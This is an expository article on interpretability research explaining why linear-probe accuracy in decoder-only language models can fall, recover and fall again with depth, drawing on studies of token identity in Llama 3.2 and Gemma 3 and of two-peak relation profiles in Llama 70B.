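# Non-monotonic layer profiles in decoder-only language models: why probe performance can fall, rise and fall again with depth

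## What a layer profile measures, and how it can fall and rise again

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. To study what happens in these layers, researchers often train a small classifier on the numbers at one layer to identify, for example, the input word or whether a verb is in the past tense. They repeat this at every layer and plot the scores against depth to get a curve called a layer profile. Many profiles rise to a peak and then decline, or decline from the start. For some properties in some models, though, the curve falls, partly recovers and falls again, or has two separate peaks. For other properties, it stays nearly flat.

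### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT and Llama families. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and every layer changes that vector by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. With x for the vector at position i as it enters the layer, they come to:

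x_mid = x + attention(vectors at positions 1 to i)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Only attention moves content between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every position it can draw on, forms a weighted sum of the vectors there, passes it through a learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In a decoder-only model, a head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, which is called causal attention. In "The cat that chased the dogs is sleeping", the vector at "is" can therefore receive content from "cat", but the vector at "cat" can't receive any from "chased". The feedforward step is a small nonlinear network that processes each position separately.

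The vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream, a view that Ferrando and colleagues take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After any layer, the stream at a position equals the embedding plus every update so far. No layer overwrites the vector, so an early signal stays in the sum until a later layer adds something close to its opposite. The signal can still become harder to find, because each layer receives only the total, and early features are, in the words of *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), "no longer individually addressable". Some recent designs drop the plain sum for this reason. In the Attention Residuals scheme, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, each layer takes a learned weighted combination of earlier layers' outputs, so a late layer can use an early output directly. The Llama, Gemma and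 Qwen models behind most published profiles use the plain sum.

### Probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these small classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, adds an offset b and converts the result into probabilities for the possible labels. The model's weights stay frozen, so fitting the probe does not change the model. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

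In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, the profiles were almost perfectly smooth. On ResNet-50, which also has residual connections, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with a single reversal of one percentage point. But those probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to output. Training pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable, and the earlier layers build toward that. A probe on a language model usually predicts something else, such as the current word or its grammatical number, while the model is trained to predict the next token. That objective doesn't require the probe's performance to rise or fall steadily with depth.

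Li and Subramani (2025) follow typical current practice in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They ran whole sentences through 25 models, saved the residual-stream vector of a target word (its last token, if it had several) at every layer, and fitted two probes per layer: a ridge-regularised linear regression and a small nonlinear network with 64 hidden units. They also subtracted each probe's accuracy on random labels, a correction known as selectivity. Probing every layer takes a lot of compute, and *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of picking a middle layer, on the theory that it holds the most information. Researchers who do probe every layer mostly look for the highest score, and Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, call this focus on the best-scoring layers the standard way to interpret a probe.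 Both habits are risky if the middle of the curve is a trough or if the curve has two peaks.

The height of a profile at a given layer therefore depends on the property, the position and the type of probe. Rocchetti and Ferrara point out in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* that a low score can mean either that the information is absent from the vector or that it is present in a form the probe cannot use. If a layer only rotates its vectors, so that the past tense lies along a different axis, the score stays the same because the new probe trained at that layer learns the new axis.

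### The double dip and the two-peak profile

A double dip is a profile that falls, partly recovers and falls again. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for token identity, meaning how well a linear probe can identify the token at a position from that position's vector. "Double dip" is a descriptive label, but Rizwan and colleagues use the term "non-monotonic", and "valley" for the low stretch in the middle.

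A two-peak profile rises, falls, rises and falls again. It is easy to confuse with a double dip because both contain two falls and one valley, but they start differently. A double dip starts near its maximum because the property is already in the embedding. For example, the embedding of "cat" identifies the word before any layer has run. A two-peak profile starts low because the model has to compute the property from several words, as with the relation between two nouns. It then peaks twice inside the network, whereas a double dip has one partial recovery. A graph that omits the embedding and the first few layers may cut off the initial rise of a two-peak profile, making it look like a double dip.

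The final fall can also appear or disappear independently of the first. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compares two versions of a 36-layer model that takes in images as well as text. The probe estimates a non-linguistic property, how far the objects in an image are from the camera. In the base model, the score starts at about 0.71, falls to 0.66 near layer 8 and rises to its maximum of 0.76 in the last layers. The second version was trained further to control a robot. Its scores are lower throughout and show the same early drop and mid-depth recovery, but they then drop to their lowest value at the final layer, 0.25 below the base model. Since the probe and its training were identical in all 72 cases, the final fall most likely comes from the retraining, and an explanation of the first fall need not account for it.

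### The ordering of 2019

Such curves run against an expectation from studies of BERT, a 2018 encoder model in which every position can use the words on both sides of it. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes for ten properties on each of its 12 layers and summarised the results as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. For instance, the probe for sentence length did best at layer 3, and the probe for the sentence's top-level phrase structure did best at layer 7. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order, with parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Together the two papers suggested that a model moves from form to meaning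 as depth increases, and that surface information fades once and does not return.

The evidence was less tidy than the summary. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of the early research, noted that only one of the semantic properties in the Jawahar study peaked at the last layer, while three others peaked near the middle and then got considerably worse. For one surface property, which word a sentence contained, accuracy rose from 24.9% at layer 1 to 69.8% at layer 4, fell to 42.8% at layer 11 and rose again to 49.1% at layer 12. Tenney and colleagues gave each probe a weighted mixture of layers and recorded how much the score improved as they added one layer at a time, instead of plotting layer profiles. A probe that can still use layer 5 loses little if layer 12 is worse, so this method mostly hides a dip. They chose it because information may be spread over several layers and the model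 may discard some of it higher up. Their result concerns the depth at which a property first becomes available, and it is compatible with a later dip.

### How a lower layer can read worse than a higher one

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input, which makes a recovery seem paradoxical at first. Alain and Bengio cite the formal version of this limit, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the text up to position i, Y the vectors at positions 1 to i after one layer, and Z the vectors at the same positions after the next. Causal attention makes Z a function of Y alone, so the inequality holds, and the visible positions taken together never gain information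 about the text.

A probe normally gets only one position, though, and the inequality does not apply to a single position. The new vector at "is" depends on the old vector at "is" and also on the old vectors at "The", "cat" and the rest. If attention copies the subject's grammatical number from "cat" to "is", a probe at "is" can detect a singular subject that it could not detect a layer earlier.

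This route is largely unavailable for token identity in a decoder-only model. The vectors at earlier positions depend only on earlier tokens, so they contain no information about the current token beyond what can be guessed from the preceding text. Once that text is fixed, the current position's new vector depends on the current token only through its old vector. The inequality therefore applies again, and the information the vector contains about its own token, beyond what the context provides, cannot increase from layer to layer. Attention can still bring in context that makes the token easier to guess, but any further recovery has to come from information that was already in the vector and became easier to read. BERT doesn't have this limit, because later positions can copy a word's identity and pass it back to the word's own position.

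Information can become easier to read from a vector even when the amount of information doesn't grow. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. Now let a feedforward step add a third coordinate, c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when a and b are both 1. The quantity a + b − 2c is 1 exactly when a and b differ, so a linear probe on the longer vector can classify all four combinations correctly. But c adds no information, because it is computed from a and b. Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of its image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person looking at them can't see the lion.

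Evidence is mixed on how often this gap matters in trained models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), two methods that translate internal vectors into vocabulary words both missed the model's answer at every layer, scoring 0.081, while a small nonlinear probe had the answer among its top ten guesses 91.2% of the time at layer 38. The probe scored 34.6% on control labels, so its capacity explains part of that figure but not most of it. Both failed methods were more constrained than an ordinary linear probe, since one reuses the model's own output matrix and the other adds only a rescaling and an offset for each coordinate. The comparison therefore does not show that a fully trained linear probe would have failed too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that results depended less on the choice of decoder. It compared how much of the input a decoder could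 reconstruct from trained and from random networks, and replacing a linear decoder with one 16 times as wide left the direction of the difference unchanged in 18 of 20 cases. A linear profile may therefore track the information fairly well in one setting and badly in another, and finding out which requires a comparison with a stronger probe.

### A double dip in one dimension

A double dip can be modelled with a single coordinate of the residual stream. Suppose that this coordinate holds h = s·y + e, where y is a binary feature (+1 for plural and −1 for singular, both equally common), s is the signal strength, and e is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The best probe on h alone guesses plural when h is above zero. It is right with probability Φ(s/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so its accuracy depends only on the ratio of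 signal to noise.

| Stage | Signal s | Noise σ | Ratio s/σ | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| A layer cancels most of the signal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 65.5% |
| A later layer writes it back | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 94.5% |
| Unrelated content accumulates | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 69.1% |

The second stage adds −0.8y to the residual stream, the third adds +0.6y, and the fourth adds independent content with a standard deviation of about 1.52, which combines with the original 0.5 to give a standard deviation of 1.6.

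Real models do cancel signals. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) traced the output of one first-layer attention head through a four-layer model. Two layers later, six of the eight heads add vectors pointing the opposite way, which together remove 90.7% of that output. The cancellation disappeared when the experimenters stopped those six heads from receiving the first head's output, so it was a response to that output and not a coincidence. The study measured the size of the signal, not a probe's accuracy, and it demonstrates only the first fall.

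The layer that restores the feature in the third row must use another copy of it, because rescaling the weakened coordinate would not improve the accuracy. Multiplying that coordinate by four would raise the signal from 0.2 to 0.8, but it would also raise the noise from 0.5 to 2.0 and leave the accuracy at 65.5%. If the other copy lay along another direction of the same vector, in a form that a linear probe can read, a probe on the whole vector would find it and its accuracy would never have dipped. So when the accuracy of a linear probe with access to every coordinate dips and recovers, the copy was either at another position or in the same vector in a form that the probe read poorly. Causal attention mostly rules out the first possibility when the feature is the identity of the current token.

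The first fall in the table happens because the signal shrinks to a fifth of its size while the noise stays the same. The second happens because unrelated content obscures the signal, which stays at 0.8. A probe with many dimensions can sometimes undo the second kind of fall. If the unrelated content also appears by itself in another coordinate, as it may when a layer writes it along several directions, the probe can subtract that coordinate from h. This leaves 0.8y plus the original noise, and accuracy returns to 94.5%. The same subtraction can't undo the first fall, because the unrelated content isn't present yet. To reach 97.7% again with a signal of 0.2, a probe would have to reduce the original noise from 0.5 to 0.1, which it can do only if other coordinates also carry nearly all of that noise.

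## Token identity in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3: a fall, a partial recovery and a second fall

The clearest measured example of a profile that falls twice is token identity in the June 2026 paper by Rizwan and colleagues. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, the token is easy to read near the embedding, hardest to read at about 40 to 60% of the depth, somewhat easier after that, and harder again towards the output. The hardest range is roughly layers 11 to 17 of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and roughly layers 19 to 29 of the 48 in Gemma 3 12B. The partial recovery is unusual, since Li and Subramani describe lexical identity across their 25 models as prominent early and increasingly weak with depth.

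Rizwan and colleagues measured this curve as part of a study of how far a model's vectors reflect the words of a text instead of its meaning, so they paired the token probe with two tests of meaning. They also tested embedding models, which are language models trained further to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors. These include KaLM, which is based on Gemma 3 12B, and the embedding version of Qwen3 8B.

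### How the probe identifies a token

The text comes from WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 50 tokens. Rizwan and colleagues typically capped each split of the data at 3,000 sequences, which leaves at most about 150,000 positions for training. The language model stays frozen. For a hidden vector h at one position and one layer, the probe computes

z = W h + b

score(v) = s · cos(z, E_v)

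P(v) = exp(score(v)) / Σ_u exp(score(u))

Here E_v is the row for token v in the model's input embedding matrix, which also stays frozen. The sum in the last line runs over the whole vocabulary. W starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so the untrained probe picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to h. Training adjusts W, b and s separately for each layer to raise the probability of the correct token.

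The scale s is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1 and Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. In an idealised case, z has a cosine of 1 with the correct row and 0 with all the others. With s = 1, the correct token would get a probability of only about 0.002%, because every other token also contributes to the sum. With s = 20, it would get 99.97%.

An ordinary linear classifier would learn a separate weight vector for each token. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose hidden vectors have 3,072 coordinates, it would need about 394 million weights. It also could not learn anything useful about tokens missing from the training text, and 150,000 positions of Wikipedia prose would leave out most of the vocabulary. W has only 9.4 million weights, and the probe can identify tokens that did not occur in its training text because it compares z with existing embeddings. *Word Recovery in Large Language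 Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) also uses the input embeddings as the reference. It fed models single characters and found that a substantial fraction of the whole-word tokens became recoverable from the hidden vectors.

Sharing a single W across all tokens limits which linear classifiers the probe can learn. Dividing z by its length changes every token's score by the same factor, so the probe predicts the token with the largest value of E_v · (W h + b), where each E_v has been scaled to length 1. This is a linear classifier whose weight vector for token v must be Wᵀ E_v.

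An example with four tokens in two dimensions shows how the restriction can make a probe fail. Suppose the embeddings of A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south, and a layer swaps the first two, so that A points north and B east. The four vectors are still distinct, so a classifier with separate weights for each token gets all of them right, but the shared-W probe can't. It would have to map A closest to east and D closest to south, which puts the sum of those two outputs below the line from south-west to north-east. It would also have to map B closest to north and C closest to west, which puts their sum above that line. But the hidden vectors of A and D cancel, as do those of B and C, so both sums equal 2b, where b is the probe's bias, and 2b can't be on both sides of the line. With thousands of dimensions, W has far more free parameters, though Llama 3.2 3B still has about 42 times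 as many tokens as dimensions.

Rizwan and colleagues describe accuracy as accessibility "in a space aligned with the model's input embedding geometry". To discourage large remappings, they added a small penalty on the distance between W and the identity, but it hardly restricts the probe. If every entry of W moved by 0.01, the penalty would add less than 0.001 to the loss. A layer that only rotated all its vectors would therefore not produce a valley, but rearranging the tokens relative to one another might, even if each token remained easy to separate from the rest.

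### Whether the token is missing or only hard to read

Another experiment suggests that the frozen embeddings aren't the whole explanation. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the sense of a word, such as whether "bank" means the edge of a river or a financial institution. The probes covered the 1,000 senses most frequent in the training set, with labels from SemCor, a corpus annotated with word senses. In both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, performance falls at intermediate depth and partly recovers in the second half, without exceeding its early-layer level. The dip occurs in much the same place as it does for the token-identity probes, even though the sense probes don't predict rows of the embedding matrix.

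The experiment is weaker as evidence about meaning. A probe that can distinguish "bank" from "run" can rule out nearly all of the 1,000 senses without using the context. If the word becomes harder to decode, the score for its sense will fall too, so the valleys in both scores could have the same cause.

The token remains recoverable from the vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden vectors in a decoder-only transformer, and gives a procedure for recovering the prompt. The procedure reconstructs the exact text from the stored vectors for all positions at a single layer. It starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until the resulting vector matches the stored one, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. A later recovery in probe accuracy can therefore draw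 on information already in the vector, as the data processing inequality requires. However, this procedure uses the language model itself as the decoder and needs the exact prefix, so we can't infer from this result how easily a later layer could use the token.

Part of the valley could also come from trouble fitting the probe. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) documents such a case with next-token probes. Linear probes performed better on models with gated attention, a modification that suppresses a few extremely large coordinates in the hidden vectors, than on ordinary models. The experimenters then standardised every coordinate before fitting, which leaves the range of possible linear probes unchanged, and concluded that the two kinds of model held comparable amounts of linearly readable information. The original gap came from the optimisation. Rizwan and colleagues apply W to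 the hidden vectors directly and use a learning rate of 0.001, so layers with a few huge coordinates may be harder to fit than others. Repeating the fit with standardised coordinates would show how much this matters.

### Sentences with the same words and a different meaning

For the first test of meaning, Rizwan and colleagues used triplets: an anchor sentence, a paraphrase of it in different words, and a distractor that keeps most of the anchor's words but changes what they mean. At each layer they turned every sentence into one vector and counted a success when the anchor was closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor:

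success rate = (triplets with sim(anchor, paraphrase) > sim(anchor, distractor)) / (all triplets)

One triplet has the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." Its paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and its distractor replaces "inside" in the anchor with "outside". The distractor keeps seven of the anchor's eight words and the paraphrase keeps three, so a similarity measure based only on shared words would fail. Random vectors would succeed about half the time.

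This triplet comes from SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions. The test uses the text of all 4,752 items, without the images. Some distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, and others swap two objects or two attributes within the sentence. Another 5,000 items come from CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts. For example, the anchor might be "Justin Fleming was originally from", while the paraphrase uses "native to" and the distractor names a different person. Each CounterFact item has 25 triplets, for a total of 125,000.

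The shape of the success-rate curve depends on how one turns a sentence into a vector. The curve had a valley at mid-depth when Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, but it mostly levelled off when they used only the last token's vector. An average includes a direct contribution from every word, including those the anchor and distractor share, while the last token's vector contains only that token and what attention has moved there. The averaged result is therefore evidence about the typical token vector and doesn't apply to a classifier that reads the final position.

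The wording of the instruction before each sentence made little difference to the curves for averaged vectors. Rizwan and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact with several instructions and compared the resulting curves using distance correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 for strongly dependent ones. The mean correlation was 0.993 for averaged vectors and 0.78 for last-token vectors, whose curves differed mostly in the second half of the network.

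The averaged result is odd because shared words distort the comparison most at about the depth where the token probe recovers the words least accurately. The paper is also inconsistent about what happens to meaning at that depth. Its abstract describes lexical and semantic signals degrading together, but its conclusion describes semantic fidelity as nearly constant across the valley.

A simple model of similarity resolves the apparent contradiction between the probe and the triplets. Let the similarity of two sentences be L times the share of the anchor's words that they have in common, plus M if they mean the same thing. In the motorcycle triplet, the distractor scores 7L/8 and the paraphrase 3L/8 + M, so the test succeeds only if M is greater than L/2. Suppose an early layer has L = 1.0 and M = 0.6. The paraphrase then scores higher, by 0.975 to 0.875. If a middle layer has L = 0.5 and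 M = 0.2, words count for half as much as before, but the distractor scores higher, by 0.4375 to 0.3875. The success rate depends on the size of M relative to L, not on the absolute size of either. A low rate is therefore compatible with weak token identity, but it doesn't show by itself that meaning has weakened too.

Rizwan and colleagues found the same susceptibility to shared words in two practical tools. For 500 news articles, they had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore, a standard measure of summary quality that compares token vectors, scored this text at least as high as the genuine summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the summary, did so in 20%. They also made 2,000 successive edits to facts stored in Llama 3 8B and checked prompts about other facts. The model's top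 prediction changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edit and for 49.3% of those worded differently, so most of the damage evidently had little to do with wording. Neither experiment compares layers, so the results are relevant to how long surface form persists, but not to the valley.

### Embedding tasks, and the case for strong middle layers

The other test of meaning used tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which is used to compare text vectors. Scores show a valley at mid-depth for classification (such as sorting customers' banking questions by intent), retrieval (matching a query to relevant documents) and semantic similarity (reproducing human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning), but not for clustering. Rizwan and colleagues suspect that the data and the way the benchmark evaluates clustering explain the exception, but they leave the question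 open.

From the token probe and these tasks, the researchers conclude that the layers from about 40 to 60% of depth form a transitional zone that represents both surface form and meaning poorly. The clustering result fits poorly with this interpretation, because clustering by topic uses much the same distinctions as classification by topic, so a general loss of meaning should lower both. Pooling also complicates the comparison between models, because the researchers averaged the token vectors of pretrained and instruction-tuned models but used the last token for embedding models.

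Other researchers have found that the middle layers perform best. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, scored every layer of several models, including the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 MTEB tasks. The best layer was often around mid-depth, and it beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on larger decoder-only models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, 10 to 20% above the early and late layers.

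Some of this disagreement comes from how the papers summarise their results. A curve with high points at 30% and 70% of depth and a valley at 50% would peak inside the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give. A layer in the valley could still beat the final layer, the comparison that Skean and colleagues emphasise. Their 32 tasks include clustering, where Rizwan and colleagues found no valley, so averaging over all of them could make a valley in the other tasks look shallower.

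Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that models do best on embedding tasks at the layers where the token vectors are most compressed, meaning that a few directions dominate them. This still conflicts with the account of Rizwan and colleagues, who place the best separation of meaning later, after the vectors have begun to spread out again. We could tell which description is right from separate curves for each task, using the same models and pooling, but not from averages over all tasks.

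An earlier study supports the claim about words and contradicts the one about meaning. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained small nonlinear probes on the last-token vectors of five decoder-only models with about 7 billion parameters each, among them Llama 3 8B, Pythia and Mistral. One probe tested for which of a set of words occurred in the sentence. Its accuracy dropped sharply after the first few layers and tended to rise again in later ones. Other probes tested for swapped words, clauses in the wrong order and a word that made no sense in context. Their accuracy generally came close to its peak in the middle of the network and stayed there.

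So a loss and partial return of lexical information doesn't depend on the shared-W probe or on Rizwan and colleagues' choice of models. But the return may have a different source here, because Cheng and colleagues looked for words anywhere in the sentence, and attention can copy those words from earlier positions to the last one at any layer. A decoder-only model mostly can't recover the current token's identity this way. The flat curves for meaning agree with Rizwan and colleagues' last-token curves, which level off, and suggest that the valley in meaning is mainly a property of averaged vectors.

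*Rep2Text* (2025) used a much more flexible decoder, training adapters to reconstruct a 16-token Wikipedia passage from the last token's vector alone, at six depths of Llama 3.1 8B. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32 (31 to 47% of depth), which overlaps the start of the supposedly weak zone. Sentence structure was recovered best near layer 10, and names of people and places near layer 15. The last position has to collect most of the passage from other tokens, so recovery should peak later than it does for token identity. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a middle zone that is poor in every kind of information.

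*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of a valley in performance for averaged vectors. The researchers cut long documents in two and tested whether the averaged vector of the first part could pick out its own continuation among the others. With hidden vectors, the earliest layers did best, performance then fell quickly, and the later layers recovered only part of the loss. When the researchers averaged the attention value vectors instead, performance rose steadily with depth, which suggests that the information survives the valley.

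Each layer computes value vectors by normalising the hidden vectors entering it and multiplying them by a fixed matrix, so a value vector can't contain anything about the document that the hidden vector at that position lacked. If averaged value vectors match documents well at a depth where averaged hidden vectors match them badly, the hidden vectors contained the relevant information, but plain similarity between their averages didn't reveal it. Normalising each token's vector before averaging may explain much of the difference, since it stops one token with an enormous vector from dominating the average. The matrix may also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

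Rizwan and colleagues found a similar valley in the embedding model with full attention, in which every token can attend to the whole text. The model's representation entropy, which measures how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions, stayed roughly constant across depth. In that model, at least, neither causal attention nor a drop in entropy can be necessary for a valley. But the model had extra training for similarity, and information can flow back from later tokens to earlier ones, so its curve may have a different cause from the curves of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

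The study can't settle this, because Rizwan and colleagues measured the models without changing them. They note that their probes don't establish a mechanism. They also took vectors only at the end of each layer, after both attention and the feedforward step had added their output, so they can't attribute the fall or the recovery to either one. The sample is also narrow, since the main models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and KaLM is derived from Gemma. A causal test would have to prevent the drop in entropy in one of the decoder-only models and then retrain the token probes.

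## Relations and analogies in 70-billion-parameter models: two separate peaks

A single embedding is enough to identify a token, but not to tell whether two words such as "church" and "organ" are related. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed for such relations at every layer of two Llama models. The scores peaked once in the 3-billion-parameter model but twice in the 70-billion-parameter model, falling in between. Scores for four-word analogies also peaked twice in the larger model.

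### The texts and the probes

The simplest texts name one object, as in "An apple". Bogdan used 300 objects and 20 properties that people had listed for them, such as being edible, and trained a support vector machine at each layer to predict whether an object has a given property. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The scores come from six-fold cross-validation, which splits the objects into six parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other five.

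Three datasets cover relations between two things. The first has 342 pairs of an object and a scene, such as a tractor on a farm or a poker table in a prison, with human ratings of how likely each combination is. A ridge regression predicted these ratings, with all texts containing the same object kept in the same fold. The second has 60 word pairs that people rated for relatedness, each in both orders, as in "A church and organ". The third pairs a food with an animal, and the probe classifies whether the animal would eat the food.

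The food dataset has the best controls. The vector for a text can be written as F + A + M, where F depends only on the food, A only on the animal and M on the combination. Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. A leaf is a "yes" next to a deer and a "no" next to a lion, so a probe that had only learned to recognise leaves would get the test texts wrong. Bogdan also standardised the vectors for each food, which removes F. What remains of A is the same whether the deer is paired with a leaf or a steak, so only M can separate those two texts.

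The analogies have a similar safeguard. "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid. Swapping the second and fourth nouns makes it invalid, but a probe can detect this from the first pair alone, because a seed and a chicken don't go together. Swapping the third and fourth nouns is harder to detect, because "a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg" keeps both pairs and only reverses one. Each of the 50 analogies has four valid orders. If each valid order is matched with a version that reverses its second pair, every noun ends one valid text and one invalid text, and every opening pair is equally common in both groups. Validity then depends only on whether the two pairs run in the same direction. A linear probe can't compute this from the two directions separately, so it can succeed only if the model has already combined them.

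At each layer, all these probes read the residual stream as it enters, the vector that attention adds to it, and the vector that the feedforward step adds.

| Model and property | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, single objects | 2–7 of 28 | 7–25% |
| 3B, two-item relations | 8–12 of 28 | 29–43% |
| 3B, four-word analogies | 10–15 of 28 | 36–54% |
| 70B, relations and analogies, early peak | 12–16 of 80 | 15–20% |
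| 70B, relations and analogies, late peak | 25–33 of 80 | 31–41% |

The order in Llama-3.2-3B agrees with the 2019 picture of increasing abstraction, although the gap between relations and analogies is small. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, both peaks appear in all four experiments on short relational texts (scenes, word pairs, foods and hard analogies). The larger model's best scores are about the same as the smaller one's on scenes and word pairs, and higher on foods and hard analogies.

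The late peak in the 70B model is at almost the same relative depth as the 3B model's only relation peak. This may not be a coincidence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the separately trained 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If the same holds for Llama models, the late peak is the one both models share, and the early peak is what the larger model adds. The question would then be why relations become readable so early, rather than why they become readable again later.

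### What a layer adds and what the stream holds

Bogdan found the two peaks most distinct in the attention and feedforward outputs, and less so in the residual stream. The outputs are what a layer adds to the stream, which holds the running total. Probe performance between the peaks can therefore drop sharply on the outputs but only slightly on the stream. Suppose that each layer adds c·y plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 to a single coordinate that starts at zero, where y is +1 for related words and −1 for unrelated ones.

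| Layer | Signal added (c) | Accuracy on the layer's output | Signal in the stream | Noise in the stream | Accuracy on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 1 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 1 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 84.1% | 2 | 1.73 | 87.6% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 2.00 | 84.1% |

Layer 2 neither adds information about the relation to the residual stream nor removes it. A probe can't recover the relation from the layer's output, but the residual stream still holds the whole signal, slightly obscured by noise. Low probe performance on a layer's output is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the relation at that depth.

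A peak in the outputs is ambiguous too, because it can mean that the layer is adding the relation to the stream or removing it. If layer 2 added −0.8y, it would cancel most of the signal, and accuracy on the stream would fall to 55.6%. A probe on the layer's output would still score 78.8%, because a trained probe can read −0.8y as easily as 0.8y.

This matters for the 70B model because both peaks lie where erasure seems to be common. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which also has 80 layers. The first layers mostly reinforce the stream, but contributions in the rest of the first half tend to point against it. Around the middle, the contributions switch to reinforcing the stream and become much smaller relative to it. These results describe the stream as a whole, on ten maths problems, so they don't show whether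 any layer removes information about word relations. They do make a real loss between the peaks plausible. One could test for such a loss by fitting a probe to the stream and applying its direction to each layer's output, which would show whether the layer pushes related and unrelated pairs apart or together.

Other quantities also differ between the outputs and the residual stream, and not always in the same direction. Skean and colleagues found that representation entropy drops markedly at mid-depth in the stream, but often only mildly in the outputs before they are added to it.

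Bogdan also noticed that accuracy for the 70B model's attention outputs zigzags from one layer to the next beyond about layer 40. The differences between neighbouring layers have an average autocorrelation of −0.33 at a distance of one layer, meaning that a rise tends to precede a fall, and near zero at distances of two to four. Noise alone would also produce a negative autocorrelation. If each layer's accuracy were a constant plus independent noise, consecutive differences would share one noise term with opposite signs, and their autocorrelation would be −0.5 at a distance of one and zero beyond. The zigzags also line up across experiments, which is better evidence of a real pattern, with an average correlation of 0.31 in the 70B model and 0.06 in the 3B model. Bogdan takes this as a sign of coordination between adjacent layers, but fixed differences between layers would also produce it,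 since some layers add more information about word meaning than others.

### What the filler experiment adds

Bogdan tested how relations persist in longer texts by appending the same filler, about 100 words long, to each short text and probing the last word of the filler. The probe still had to classify the opening, for example by deciding whether a church and an organ are related. In the 3B model, accuracy remained well above chance, but the best layers were deeper than before. In the 70B model, the residual stream held the most information about the opening at around layer 35.

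Bogdan then plotted all seven relational experiments on the 70B model's attention outputs in one graph, four with short texts and three with filler. To make the curves comparable, Bogdan converted each accuracy to a z-score, its distance from that curve's mean in standard deviations. The filler curves rise where the short-text curves have their valley, and reach their maximum at the short-text curves' late peak. Z-scores remove the absolute size of a change, so the graph only compares the layers at which accuracy rises and falls.

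The two sets of curves describe different positions. Because of causal attention, words added after "organ" can't affect its vector, so the valley at "organ" also appears in the version with filler, while the vector at the last filler word gains information about the opening. The overlay therefore lines up a dip at one position with a rise at another. It doesn't show that wider context displaces a local relation within any single vector.

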